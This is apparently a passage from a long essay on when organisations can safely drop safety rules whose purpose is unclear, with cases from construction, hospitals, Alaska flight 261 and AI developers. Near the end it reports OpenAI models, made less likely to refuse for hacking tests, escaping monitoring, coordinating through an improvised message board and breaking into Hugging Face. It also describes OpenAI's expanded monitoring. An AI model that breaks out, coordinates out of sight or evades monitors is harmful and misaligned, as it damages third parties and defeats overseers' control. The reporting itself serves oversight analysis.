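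The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Eadicicco (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, whereas Ortutay described only the delay in training. The models already on sale stayed available.

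The decision shows that a developer can hold back a model without a written rule requiring it, which some critics of the rewrite might have doubted. It also seems to conflict with Karnofsky's prediction in February that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the RSP. His prediction may still be technically correct, since Amodei presented the delay as voluntary and did not say in the reported remarks that the RSP required it. Six weeks may also not count as significant, although Amodei called it "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

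The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading, but one day's price is weak evidence. The politics had also changed since February. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower progress in September, and several incidents of AI models evading human instructions had increased the pressure on developers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that Anthropic also faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally.

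A voluntary delay still differs from the promise that Anthropic dropped. Under the old policy, inadequate safeguards would have stopped training for as long as they remained inadequate, which Karnofsky thought could mean years. Anthropic chose when to begin the new delay and will end it when satisfied. The delay doesn't show what the company would do if a pause were much longer or a competitor were pulling ahead, which is when a binding promise would matter most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not. He considers even its best standards "woefully inadequate".

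Amodei still supports the idea behind the old rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes laws to govern its pace. One proposal, as Ortutay reports it, would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to what Anthropic had promised to do on its own until February, but it would also apply to competitors.

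## How often an unexplained safety rule turns out to matter

Nobody can yet say whether the provisions that OpenAI and Anthropic dropped would have prevented any harm. Other industries have been relaxing safety rules for much longer, and researchers have sometimes measured the results. Their work suggests that companies can drop some widely used paperwork without making people work less carefully, and that relaxing a rule everybody thinks they understand can contribute to a disaster. It does not show how often unexplained rules turn out to matter in general.

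Very little of this research is about rules whose purpose was no longer known. In most cases people knew what a rule was for but disagreed about whether it worked or needed to be so strict.

### A safety card with no known inventor

The closest thing to a trial of a rule with a lost rationale comes from Australian construction. It tested risk-assessment cards that workers fill in before starting a task, like the ones Provan examined at a mine. The practice is usually called "Take 5", but companies in many industries use it under more than thirty other names. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022), a study led from Griffith University, found no definite time or place of origin for the practice.

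The researchers found some likely forerunners of the modern card. In Quebec's mines, supervisors carried cards with five points to check and discuss with each pair of workers. In the 1930s, workers could take home cards about particular hazards. Later slogans were reminders to pause before a dangerous job. The modern card probably emerged around the 1990s, when companies had begun to want written records of safe behaviour. If so, it combines several older ideas, and no single drafter could have explained it.

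The researchers then listed the purposes the card might plausibly serve and looked for evidence of each. A card might help a worker plan the job, make the worker more alert, teach people about hazards, inform managers of hazards, or provide evidence that the company had taken care. The engineer at the invented laboratory could use the same method after a failed search.

The trial took place on a construction project with about 80 workers. After a three-month baseline, site managers enforced the cards, made them optional, banned them, and made them optional again. Workers completed an average of 101 cards a day under enforcement and about 10 a day when the cards were optional. Managers reported that no cards were completed during the ban, although a researcher saw two exceptions.

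Throughout the study, a researcher recorded signs of attention, such as testing equipment, going back for a forgotten item or keeping lookout for a colleague. These were no more common when managers enforced the cards than when they banned them. The researchers never saw anyone change a plan after filling in a card. Many workers completed their cards before they reached the site, as Provan had also found, so the cards could not reflect the conditions there.

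Workers who defended the cards nearly always thought the cards helped somebody else. Experienced workers said they were for novices, and people doing ordinary tasks said they were for dangerous tasks. People doing the dangerous tasks did not find the cards useful either. A developer that surveys its staff about an old rule could likewise find broad support for it even though nobody benefits from it.

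The card did have one use, protecting people from blame. During the ban, one crew still filled in cards before a risky job that was new to them. After heavy pipes fell off a crane, site management told the same crew to start filling in cards again. In a separate trial that cut back on written permits, managers told workers to take more care over their cards, since no permit would cover them if there was an accident. If a form is removed, people may therefore find another way to protect themselves. If the laboratory dropped its second signature, engineers might start copying their managers into every request.

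The study did not compare injury rates, and 80 workers over six months would have been too few to show an effect on rare accidents. The study was also too short, and had too few novices, to test whether people learn anything from the cards. But a card that changes neither plans nor attention has few other ways to prevent an accident, so the case for dropping it is good. The alliance that paid for the research would save time and money by dropping the cards, although according to the paper, it had no role in the analysis.

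### The rest of the Logan Water trials

The card study was part of a larger project by Logan Water, a utility in Queensland, and its main contractor, Downer. They first cut duplicate paperwork on routine renewals of pipes and other infrastructure in 2017 and 2018. In the Australian Water Association's *'It's not the paper that keeps us safe'* (2020), a Downer manager said that this had not reduced "safety behaviours or outcomes", and that Griffith University had independently verified this. He put the savings at about 14% of the project's cost during the trial and 9% once the company adopted the approach. Another of the association's articles estimates the long-term saving at 5% of construction costs, so the financial benefit is uncertain.

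A second stage began in 2019 and examined five controls in a more complex setting. The researchers recommended abandoning only one outright, Logan Water's version of the pre-task card. They wanted to remove generic content from site inductions and daily pre-work meetings. They thought companies could simplify the written methods for high-risk jobs so that reviews dealt only with important decisions. Permits to work were strongly associated with clutter, but the researchers thought they "have their place" and recommended using them with caution.

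Unlike the card, these four controls had fairly obvious purposes. The researchers kept the controls but rejected parts of how companies carried them out. The project chose controls that people already suspected of being cluttered, so the one-in-five figure is not a base rate for useless rules.

Logan Water cuts paperwork only on some projects. It keeps its traditional system for new or complex projects, and relies on a contractor's own system only when the work is routine and the contractor has an established safety record. In 2020, 30% of Downer's construction partners were working in an intermediate "hybrid" mode. The reassuring results therefore come mostly from projects where a mistake was least likely.

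They are also weak evidence about deaths. Logan Water's staff and contractors work up to 600,000 hours a year, equivalent to about 300 full-time workers. If one full-time construction worker in 25,000 dies at work each year, a workforce of this size would average one death about every 83 years. If the cuts doubled the risk, it would average one about every 42 years. In either case, there would very probably be no deaths during a two-year trial.

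### Obsolete practices on construction sites

A broader study, *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), looked for useless safety work without removing any. It drew on three focus groups and visits to 11 active construction sites. According to AIHS, the focus groups included 29 safety professionals, and the site visits totaled about 200 hours of observation.

The researchers identified 11 types of clutter. Only two describe practices that have little value even when done well. The first is practices based on incorrect assumptions, such as using the total number of recorded injuries to judge the risk of serious ones. The second is practices that people keep by habit after circumstances have changed. A safety coordinator described one such policy as "generic and outdated" and said it no longer matched what people did. Critics of Chesterton's fence have rules like this in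 mind, but the study does not establish whether anyone still knew why the company had introduced this one.

The other nine types are ways of wasting effort within an activity that could be useful. One crew heard the same hazard information in three meetings about the same task on the same day. A worker in the third meeting could reasonably call it pointless, but cancelling all three would leave the crew without the information. Similarly, an employee who complains about a safety provision may be right that colleagues carry it out badly but wrong to conclude that the company doesn't need it.

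The study counted types of clutter, so we can't use it to estimate what share of safety rules are obsolete. Its evidence is practitioners' opinions and researchers' observations. Raheemy and colleagues say a causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence, and they repeat Lim and colleagues' warning about removing real protection.

### Hospitals that stopped requiring gowns and gloves

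Hospitals have better data, but on a rule whose purpose is well known. Many require staff to wear gowns and gloves when caring for patients who carry MRSA or VRE, two kinds of bacteria that resist important antibiotics. These "contact precautions" are meant to keep staff from spreading the bacteria to other patients. Some hospitals dropped the requirement because they doubted that it added much to measures such as hand washing. The precautions also have drawbacks. *Vancomycin-Resistant Enterococci*, a review of research on VRE, reports that staff spend less time with patients who are under them.

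Martin, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Contact precautions for MRSA and VRE*, cite a 2015 survey in which only 7% of hospitals had stopped using these precautions. But another survey that year found that 60% of hospital epidemiologists wanted an alternative, according to *Contact precautions for the control of endemic pathogens*. That review also describes a hospital that reduced its use of the precautions by 45% and saved $700,000 a year on protective equipment. Its infection rates had already been falling, and the trend did not change.

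When infections are already falling, a simple before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret, because they might have fallen faster if the hospital had kept the precautions. *Impact of discontinuation of contact precautions* reports a more careful study of a hospital that stopped using contact precautions for MRSA in December 2020. MRSA infections fell 29%, from 4.22 to 2.98 per 10,000 patient days. Ending the precautions is unlikely to have caused most of that drop, so something else had probably changed too.

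The researchers also used genome sequencing to look for cases of bacteria spreading from one patient to another, which the precautions are meant to prevent. They found 7 cases before the change and 11 after it. They estimated that the rate after the change was 0.90 times the rate before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 2.55. The study found no evidence of harm, but it could easily have missed some, because the interval runs from a 70% fall in the rate to more than a doubling.

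Results for other bacteria are similar. In October 2021, Stanford University's hospital stopped requiring single rooms, gowns and gloves for VRE infections. *Impact of stopping contact precautions on vanA plasmid transmission, Northern California, 2021–2023* reports no VRE outbreaks in the nine months before the change or the 13 months studied after it. *Impact of Discontinuing Contact Precautions for Multidrug-resistant Gram-negative Enterobacteriaceae* (Karunakaran, Ludwig and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier studies found no change in infections with another common group of resistant bacteria.

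Evidence from intensive care points the other way. *Update on infection prevention in the ICU* cites a study by Evans and colleagues in which high-risk units had more MRSA infections after they stopped both contact precautions and routine testing for carriers, though it is hard to tell which change mattered. Dropping the precautions may be safe on an ordinary ward but dangerous in intensive care, where patients are much sicker.

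Knowing why hospitals had adopted the precautions helped the researchers decide what to measure. Total infections can rise or fall for many reasons, so they looked for transmission between patients. Someone who removed a rule without knowing its purpose might choose the wrong measure and conclude that the removal had done no harm.

### How Alaska Airlines came to grease a part less often

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The plane was an MD-83, a jet in the MD-80 family. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to a worn nut in the tail.

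The nut was part of the mechanism that tilts the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing that helps keep the plane's nose level. A motor turns a steel screw, called a jackscrew, through the nut. The nut is made of a softer metal and wears down by design, so mechanics have to grease it and periodically measure how loose it has become. On flight 261, about 90% of the thickness of its threads had worn away before the rest sheared off. No other part of the plane could do the same job.

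The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) describes how the airline changed the time between lubrications. Airlines group routine maintenance into packages. Alaska called its packages A, B and C checks, and performed C checks least often.

| Year | Flight hours between lubrications | What the airline changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | Greased the jackscrew at every second B check |
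| 1987 | 500 | Greased it at every B check |
| 1988 | 1,000 | Abolished B checks and moved the task to every eighth A check |
| 1991 | 1,200 | Lengthened the time between A checks from 125 to 150 hours |
| 1994 | 1,600 | Lengthened the time between A checks to 200 hours |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | Gave the task its own schedule of once every eight months |

In 1991 and 1994, the airline scheduled A checks less often. It still told mechanics to grease the jackscrew at every eighth A check, so they greased it less often. The people who made these changes may not have thought about the jackscrew. The NTSB could not determine what justification, if any, the airline had offered for the changes in 1988, 1991 and 1994.

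### What the airline and the manufacturer knew

The manufacturer, Douglas, had originally specified lubrication every 300 to 350 flight hours in a 1964 document for the DC-9, from which the MD-80 was derived. Its first maintenance planning documents for airlines instead recommended 600 to 900 hours. The reason for the original interval could still be found. Tests on the DC-9 and experience with the older DC-8 had indicated that frequent lubrication would let the screw last its intended 30,000 flight hours.

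Alaska Airlines had also received the advice. In September 1991, before the changes of 1994 and 1996, the manufacturer sent operators a letter repeating its recommendation of 600 hours, and the NTSB confirmed that the airline's maintenance department had a copy. The NTSB did not establish whether the people who made those changes had read the letter, or whether anyone at the airline knew the basis for the figure.

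An engineer who did read the letter could have taken it as evidence that longer greasing intervals did no harm. It included a survey in which DC-9 operators greased the jackscrew every 1,329 hours on average, and MD-80 operators every 804 hours. The nuts on the DC-9s wore slightly more slowly, although averages can hide a few badly worn parts.

In 1996, the manufacturer raised its own recommended lubrication interval to 3,600 hours. According to testimony and company documents, the people revising it did not consider the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours. They did not consult the design engineers, who were unaware of the change. An official from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, testified that reliability data supported the longer interval. But the group he chaired had considered lubrication as part of a larger package and had not analysed each task separately.

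Alaska Airlines then used the new recommendation to justify its own increase to about 2,550 hours. A manager who checked the manufacturer's latest advice would have thought the airline was being cautious. To find the original reason, the manager would have had to look at older documents or talk to the designers.

Everybody knew that grease reduces wear, so the airline was not removing a rule that nobody could explain. But the people who set the new intervals may not have known, or may not have considered, why mechanics needed to apply grease so often. The NTSB explains that a short interval provides a margin for error. If a mechanic misses one lubrication or does it badly, the old grease will probably last until the next one.

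That margin was hard to see in the airline's records. Greasing every eight months was enough to prevent excessive wear on nearly all of its MD-80s. On the plane that crashed, mechanics had missed or inadequately done at least the last scheduled lubrication, and probably earlier ones. The mechanic responsible for the last one thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, estimated about four and a half hours of work.

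The airline had weakened the backup, a measurement of wear in the nut, at the same time. Mechanics took this measurement at every second C check, and the interval grew from 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to about 9,550 in 1996. To justify the last increase, the airline reviewed the records of five planes. It found two other lubrication tasks with a history of problems and kept them on shorter schedules. The wear measurement had no such history, so the airline extended its interval along with the rest. The NTSB objected that a lack of recorded problems is not a good enough reason to do a critical task less often.

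In September 1997, mechanics measured the wear on the accident plane's nut at exactly the permitted maximum, measured it again, got a lower reading and returned the plane to service. The next measurement was due in March 2000, about a month after the crash. If the airline had followed the manufacturer's limit on the interval between measurements, mechanics would have had to measure the nut again at least 1,800 flight hours before the accident.

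The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) attributes the wear to insufficient lubrication and lists the two longer intervals and the design's lack of a fail-safe as contributing factors. After the crash, the FAA required lubrication every 650 hours, close to the manufacturer's old advice, and a wear measurement every 2,000 hours.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The NTSB investigated Alaska's maintenance schedule because 88 people had died. Airlines normally adjust their maintenance intervals to suit their operations, and FAA's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261, N963AS* says that nobody considered this airline's extensions unusual. A plane like the MD-83 has hundreds of scheduled maintenance tasks. Airlines must have lengthened the intervals for many of them without any accident, but nobody investigates those extensions in the same detail.

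Suppose that airlines lengthen 2,000 maintenance intervals, that 20 of these changes are dangerous, and that one of the 20 leads to a crash. Accident reports would then describe only that one change, so a reader who relied on them would greatly overestimate how often such changes are dangerous. Someone who divided the number of crashes by 2,000 would underestimate it, because the other 19 dangerous changes have not caused a crash yet.

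Trials of removing rules are selective too. Logan Water started with routine work, and a hospital is more likely to stop requiring gowns and gloves if its specialists already think the requirement does little. Organisations also rarely agree to trials in which removing a rule by mistake could kill many people. Published trials will therefore tend to make removal look safer than it is, while accident reports make it look more dangerous than it is.

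A better estimate would require organisations to list each removal when they make it, before anyone knows the result, to follow all removals for the same length of time, and to record early signs of trouble. The FAA began to collect some of this information after the crash. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2001), airlines with planes of this type had to report every wear measurement to the manufacturer, including those within the limit. Such records can reveal a bad maintenance schedule before parts fail.

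### What carries over to AI developers

An AI company's safety rule could easily weaken the way Alaska's lubrication rule did. OpenAI tests for its tracked dangers with each major release. If it called fewer releases major, it would test less often, but comparing versions of its framework would show no change to the requirement. Developers should therefore check how often staff do what a rule requires, as well as whether the rule is still there.

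The card study's method would also work for some internal procedures. If the invented laboratory had a long checklist for connecting computers to the internet, it could enforce the checklist for two weeks, suspend it for two weeks, and see whether engineers planned their connections differently. Any effect should appear quickly.

A trial like this would not settle whether the two-signature rule prevents a rare disaster. By a common rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in n independent attempts, the data rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 150 uneventful connections with one signature, the laboratory could rule out only failure rates above about 2%. To rule out rates above one in 5,000, it would need about 15,000 uneventful connections.

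AI developers replace their models often, and a new model may be able to do things that the old one could not. A successful trial of a looser rule this year may therefore be weak evidence that the looser rule will be safe next year. An airline can fly dozens of nearly identical planes for years, so its records on one part stay relevant.

The proportions from other industries apply even less well to AI. Researchers have found a lot of useless paperwork on building sites, where companies have had decades to accumulate it and many people understand the hazards. AI developers' safety provisions are much newer, and many address harms that have not happened yet, so the share of useless rules could be higher or lower.

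Developers are also less likely to learn from someone else's accident that removing a rule was harmful. The NTSB held a four-day public hearing on flight 261 and traced the lubrication figure to a 1964 document. AI companies mostly investigate their own incidents and decide how much to publish. If one company dropped an internal sign-off and a model later caused damage that the sign-off would have prevented, other companies might never learn of the connection.

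## How much inquiry a removal deserves

An AI laboratory can't learn from other industries how often its unexplained rules still matter, so it has to rely on its own estimate. The veto reading makes that estimate irrelevant, because an unexplained rule stays however unlikely people think it is to matter. The duty to inquire requires a search but does not specify its length. On a middle position, people should search harder for a rule's purpose when they could lose more by wrongly removing it. An engineer who wants to stop renaming log files on Fridays might ask around for ten minutes, while one who wants to drop a check on unreleased models should look much harder.

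### The cost of keeping the two-signature rule

Suppose the two-signature rule costs the hypothetical laboratory $200,000 a year. The signatories' time is a small part of this, and most of the rest comes from experiments that start late. If the rule no longer does anything, deleting it saves the whole amount. If it still matters, deleting it creates a 2% chance that year of an incident causing $500 million of harm, an expected loss of $10 million.

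The rule matters only if there is a serious danger on the test network and the second signature reduces it. Other safeguards may already deal with the danger. If the engineer sees a 29% chance of a serious danger, and a one-in-six chance that the second signature would reduce such a danger, the chance that the rule matters is about 5%.

Keeping the rule costs $200,000 for certain. Deleting it has an expected cost of $10 million multiplied by the probability that the rule matters. The two are equal at a probability of 2%, so the laboratory does better on average by keeping the rule if the probability is higher than that. An engineer who is 95% sure that the rule is useless should therefore keep it if there is no way to learn more.

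### What an answer is worth

The laboratory could also pay someone to find out whether the rule matters. It should pay at most the difference between the expected cost of deciding now and the expected cost of deciding once it knows.

If there is a 5% probability that the rule matters, the best choice without an inquiry is to keep it, at a cost of $200,000. If an inquiry were certain to find the answer, the laboratory would keep the rule only in the 5% of cases where it matters. Its expected cost would fall to $10,000, so the inquiry is worth $190,000.

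At a 1% probability, the best choice without an inquiry is to delete the rule and accept an expected loss of $100,000. If an inquiry gave a certain answer, the laboratory would keep the rule in only 1% of cases, at a cost of $200,000 each time, or $2,000 on average. The inquiry is therefore worth the difference, $98,000.

| Chance that the rule matters | Better choice without an inquiry | Expected cost of that choice | Value of a certain answer | Value of a one-in-ten chance of an answer |
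|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Delete | $10,000 | $9,800 | $980 |
| 1% | Delete | $100,000 | $98,000 | $9,800 |
| 2% | Either | $200,000 | $196,000 | $19,600 |
| 5% | Keep | $200,000 | $190,000 | $19,000 |
| 20% | Keep | $200,000 | $160,000 | $16,000 |

An answer is worth most at the break-even point, where the laboratory has the least reason to prefer either decision. Colleagues don't need to agree on the probability before they start looking. If the engineer puts it at 1% and the head of security puts it at 5%, they would make opposite decisions today, but both should be willing to spend up to $98,000 on an inquiry that was sure to succeed.

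### When the search will probably fail

Few searches are certain to succeed. Suppose the rule's author has left, the old tickets contain little detail, and a search has only a one-in-ten chance of settling the question. If the laboratory learns nothing from a failed search, the search is worth a tenth as much as one certain to succeed, which is $19,000 at a 5% probability and $9,800 at 1%. A search that costs $30,000 in staff time is then not worth doing. It would need about a 16% chance of success at the 5% probability, or 31% at the 1% probability, to justify its cost.

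The duty to inquire ends at this point, and the laboratory has to act on the estimate it held before any search. If that estimate was 5%, it keeps the rule, and if it was 1%, it deletes it, in both cases without knowing what the rule was for. Someone who holds the veto reading would object to the deletion. The calculation doesn't show that this particular rule is safe to delete, only that deciding this way lowers the expected loss across many decisions of the same kind.

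The laboratory can also search in stages, and the first steps are usually the cheapest and the most likely to work. Many software engineers look up the change that introduced a puzzling setting before they delete it, which takes a few minutes. If $1,000 of phone calls to former staff gave the engineer a one-in-ten chance of an answer, the calls would be worth making at either probability. So the duty to inquire ends only after someone has tried the cheap steps.

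The one-year horizon also matters a good deal. If the answer stayed valid for five years, a one-in-ten chance of finding it would be worth about $95,000 at a 5% probability, where the laboratory would otherwise keep the rule for that time, and about $49,000 at 1%, where it would otherwise delete the rule and bear the risk. Both exceed the $30,000 cost of the search. But answers can go out of date quickly in AI. A finding that current models cannot exploit an open connection might not hold for the next model, though a finding that the second signature stops dishonest employees might hold for a decade.

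A failed search can also be informative. Suppose a thorough search would find the rule's purpose four times in five if the rule still mattered, and would find nothing if it didn't. When that search fails, the probability that the rule matters falls from 5% to about 1%, and deleting it becomes the better choice. If a cursory search would find the purpose of a rule that still matters only one time in ten, its failure lowers the probability only to 4.5%. An engineer who reports that "nobody knows what this is for" after an afternoon of looking has therefore barely strengthened the case for deletion.

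### Whose losses count

The $500 million in the example includes harm to people outside the laboratory. If the laboratory expected to pay for only a tenth of it and counted only its own losses, its break-even probability would rise from 2% to 20%. At a 5% probability it would delete the rule, and learning for certain what the rule does would be worth $40,000 to it instead of $190,000. Such a laboratory will delete too many rules, as public choice theory would predict, and will also spend too little on finding out what they do.

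Very large harms cause the opposite problem. If the possible harm were $50 billion and the other figures stayed the same, the break-even probability would be 0.02%. Almost nobody can honestly be that sure that a rule is useless, so anyone who could describe a large enough catastrophe could again veto the removal of any rule.

Part of the answer is that the other figures should change too. A $50 billion disaster usually requires more things to go wrong than a $500 million one, so its probability should be lower. The head of security should also have to explain how requiring one signature instead of two could lead to the disaster, and estimate how likely each step is. But people are bad at estimating very small probabilities, and the result may depend on whether someone writes down one in a thousand or one in a million. For the gravest harms, the calculation is more useful for showing which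 assumption people disagree about than for deciding how much inquiry the removal deserves.

### What 150 approvals can show

The 3/n rule of thumb for uneventful connections also applies to refusals. A record of 150 requests and no refusals is therefore consistent with a refusal rate of up to about 2%, which limits how far the engineer can use that record to lower the estimate.

Suppose the signatories ought to refuse a share r of requests, and would do so. The chance of seeing no refusals in n independent requests is then (1 − r)^n. The rule of thumb comes from finding the value of r at which this chance is 5%, and treating any higher share as implausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 1.98% for 150 requests. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so 3/n is a good approximation, and statisticians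 call it the rule of three.

The engineer's record is therefore consistent with up to about 2% of requests, or three in 150, needing refusal. Even that limit assumes the signatories read what they sign. If they approve everything without looking, the absence of refusals puts no limit on how many requests were dangerous.

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule, under regulatory requirements, to put an upper limit on the possible risk of a side effect that nobody saw in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule's origin is unknown, although the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. People can rely on the rule or reject it without finding its author, because anyone can derive it in a few lines. If the laboratory could test the second signature's usefulness as directly, it would not need to know the signature's history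 either.

This 2% is a share of requests, and it matches the break-even probability, which is the chance that the rule matters at all, only by coincidence. The danger in the example is much rarer than the rule of three can detect with so little data. If staff make 150 requests a year, a 2% yearly chance of disaster means that about one request in 7,400 would lead to one. A run of 150 harmless requests would then be 98% likely if the rule matters and certain if it doesn't, so learning of one should lower the engineer's estimate of the chance that the rule matters from 5% to about 4.9%.

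People who favour keeping the rule can misuse the figure too. The head of security might suggest assuming, to be safe, that 2% of requests are disastrous. That would imply a 95% chance of at least one disaster a year without the second signature, which nobody at the laboratory believes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit to be conservative may backfire when people feed it into later decisions. It recommends being "candid" instead, by starting from everything already known about the risk and keeping the full range of uncertainty. At the laboratory, the existing knowledge would include how often models have tried to misuse network access in tests and what the other safeguards would probably catch.

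### Whether a mistaken removal would show itself

Software engineers often have an easier option than searching for the purpose of code they don't understand. They can delete the code, rebuild the program and rerun its tests. If a test fails, they restore the code from the project's history. If every test passes, nothing the tests cover depended on it.

This works because someone has already written tests for what the program must do. Code that handles a rare case may have no test, so its removal can go unnoticed until the case arises. For systems where mistakes are expensive, such as billing, engineers sometimes run the old and new versions side by side for months and compare the results before switching over.

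Some of the laboratory's procedures are similar. If another program depends on the renamed log files, it will probably fail within a week of the Friday rule's removal, somebody will complain, and the engineer can bring the rule back. Deleting requirements and restoring those that prove necessary suits a rule like that, and a long inquiry would waste money.

Removing the second signature for a one-month trial would save the laboratory about $17,000, but at a 5% probability that the rule matters, the expected loss would be about $42,000. The trial would also reveal little, because a month without harm is almost equally likely whether or not the rule matters. If the laboratory continued without the rule and updated its estimate after each harmless year, it would take about 47 such years for the probability to fall from 5% to the break-even point.

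Hospitals face a milder version of this problem. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients to ordinary wards. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is evidently low, but by the rule of three it could still be as high as about 3%.

The hospital would at least notice a cardiac arrest. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. An AI laboratory may struggle most with the first question. If a model used an open connection to copy a file to an outside server, everyone might still believe that the trial had gone well. Someone who found the copy a year later might blame the model or a faulty firewall,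 without considering that the laboratory had stopped collecting a signature.

Restoring the rule would not undo harm that occurred because it was removed. A developer can reinstate a sign-off requirement in a day, but that would not recover a model stolen while the requirement was gone.

The laboratory could estimate how often signatories miss reckless requests by planting 150 among the real ones and having one signatory review each. A single planted request would show little. If the signatories catch all 150, their miss rate is below about 2% by the rule of three. This sample would be far more informative than the engineer's existing record, which is the same size, because a careful reader ought to refuse every planted request.

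The laboratory could also borrow the side-by-side method, with both signatories still reviewing real requests but each recording a decision without seeing the other's. It would count how often the second signatory catches something the first missed, and the rule would stay in force throughout. Neither method covers dangers that the people running the test have not thought of, and an unexplained rule may well have been written to prevent one of them.

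### The gap in OpenAI's monitoring

In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and contained an AI agent that had broken into its systems. OpenAI then traced the attack to several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities internally, and had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests so that it could run these tests.

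OpenAI already monitored some models during development, concentrating on the work it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs and its staff's use of frontier models. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring had missed some of the training and other runs in which models could use tools. Constantin reported that the model that escaped was not monitored because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

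This was a gap in coverage. OpenAI had not removed a safeguard that once protected these tests, so the incident is not an example of wrongly removing a fence. It is still useful evidence about whether missing protection becomes apparent. In this case it did, but only after a break-in at another company.

An earlier warning came on 27 June, when a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). So a developer can have a working alarm and people who respond to it, and still not recognise what the alarm has detected. Anyone who plans to remove a rule and watch for trouble should decide beforehand what would count as trouble and who would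 have to act on it.

OpenAI has since widened its monitoring to cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June test continued because nobody thought it needed to stop, but under this rule the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe.

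*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimates its safety monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for it. This expense is much more visible than that of a second signature, and it gives staff a strong reason to ask whether all of the monitoring is necessary.

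OpenAI also tested its safeguards retrospectively against the incident. It said it believed that the safeguards it was using at the time on its released products would have prevented the breach, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Replaying a past case is a good way to find out whether a particular safeguard does anything, and a laboratory could replay its own near misses with one signature instead of two. But a replay tests only the kind of attack that has already happened, and OpenAI was judging its own safeguards.

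Pachocki's explanation also affects the expected-cost calculation, because an engineer who puts the chance that a rule matters at 1% is partly estimating what the models can do. OpenAI underestimated what its models could do even though it was testing for exactly the ability in question. When models are improving quickly, estimates based on last year's models will also tend to be too low. If the estimated chance is slightly below break-even, a developer should probably spend a bit longer looking for the rule's purpose.

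In a few years, an engineer who joined OpenAI after 2026 may propose saving money by monitoring only the riskiest work. The proposal would sound sensible, but it is close to what the company was doing before the breach. OpenAI has published that history, so the engineer could find it in an afternoon, which is very little work for a decision of that size.

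## Who should have to give reasons, and to whom

An OpenAI engineer who wanted to cut back the company's monitoring might have to persuade only a few managers, whereas an official at a US federal agency who wanted to drop a safety rule would need reasons that could hold up in court. The standard for those reasons, described in two Supreme Court decisions, is close to Chesterton's principle but does not match either reading of it.

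### Airbags, swearing and the duty to explain

In 1977, the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints (either airbags or automatic seatbelts), which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, before the requirement took effect, NHTSA rescinded it.

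NHTSA did give a reason. It had expected 60% of new cars to have airbags, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency could no longer predict a large increase in belt use, and it did not think such a doubtful benefit justified costs of about $1 billion.

Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court sided with them in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). All nine justices faulted NHTSA for never considering a rule that required airbags alone. The agency still believed that airbags worked, so the trouble with detachable belts was a reason to stop accepting those belts but did not by itself justify dropping the whole requirement. Lawyers for the carmakers argued against an airbag rule, but the Court disregarded their arguments because NHTSA had not made them itself.

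The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. The majority noted that someone who reattaches an automatic belt stays protected until somebody detaches it again, so inertia would favour wearing it. NHTSA had not addressed this point. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four in the minority, thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model".

The carmakers had also argued that an agency may repeal a rule simply because it is unsure that the rule works. The Court agreed that an agency may act under serious uncertainty, but said it has to explain what evidence exists and how that evidence supports the decision. It cannot "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". The agency should generally also explain why it isn't looking for more evidence before repealing the rule, which is close to a duty to inquire.

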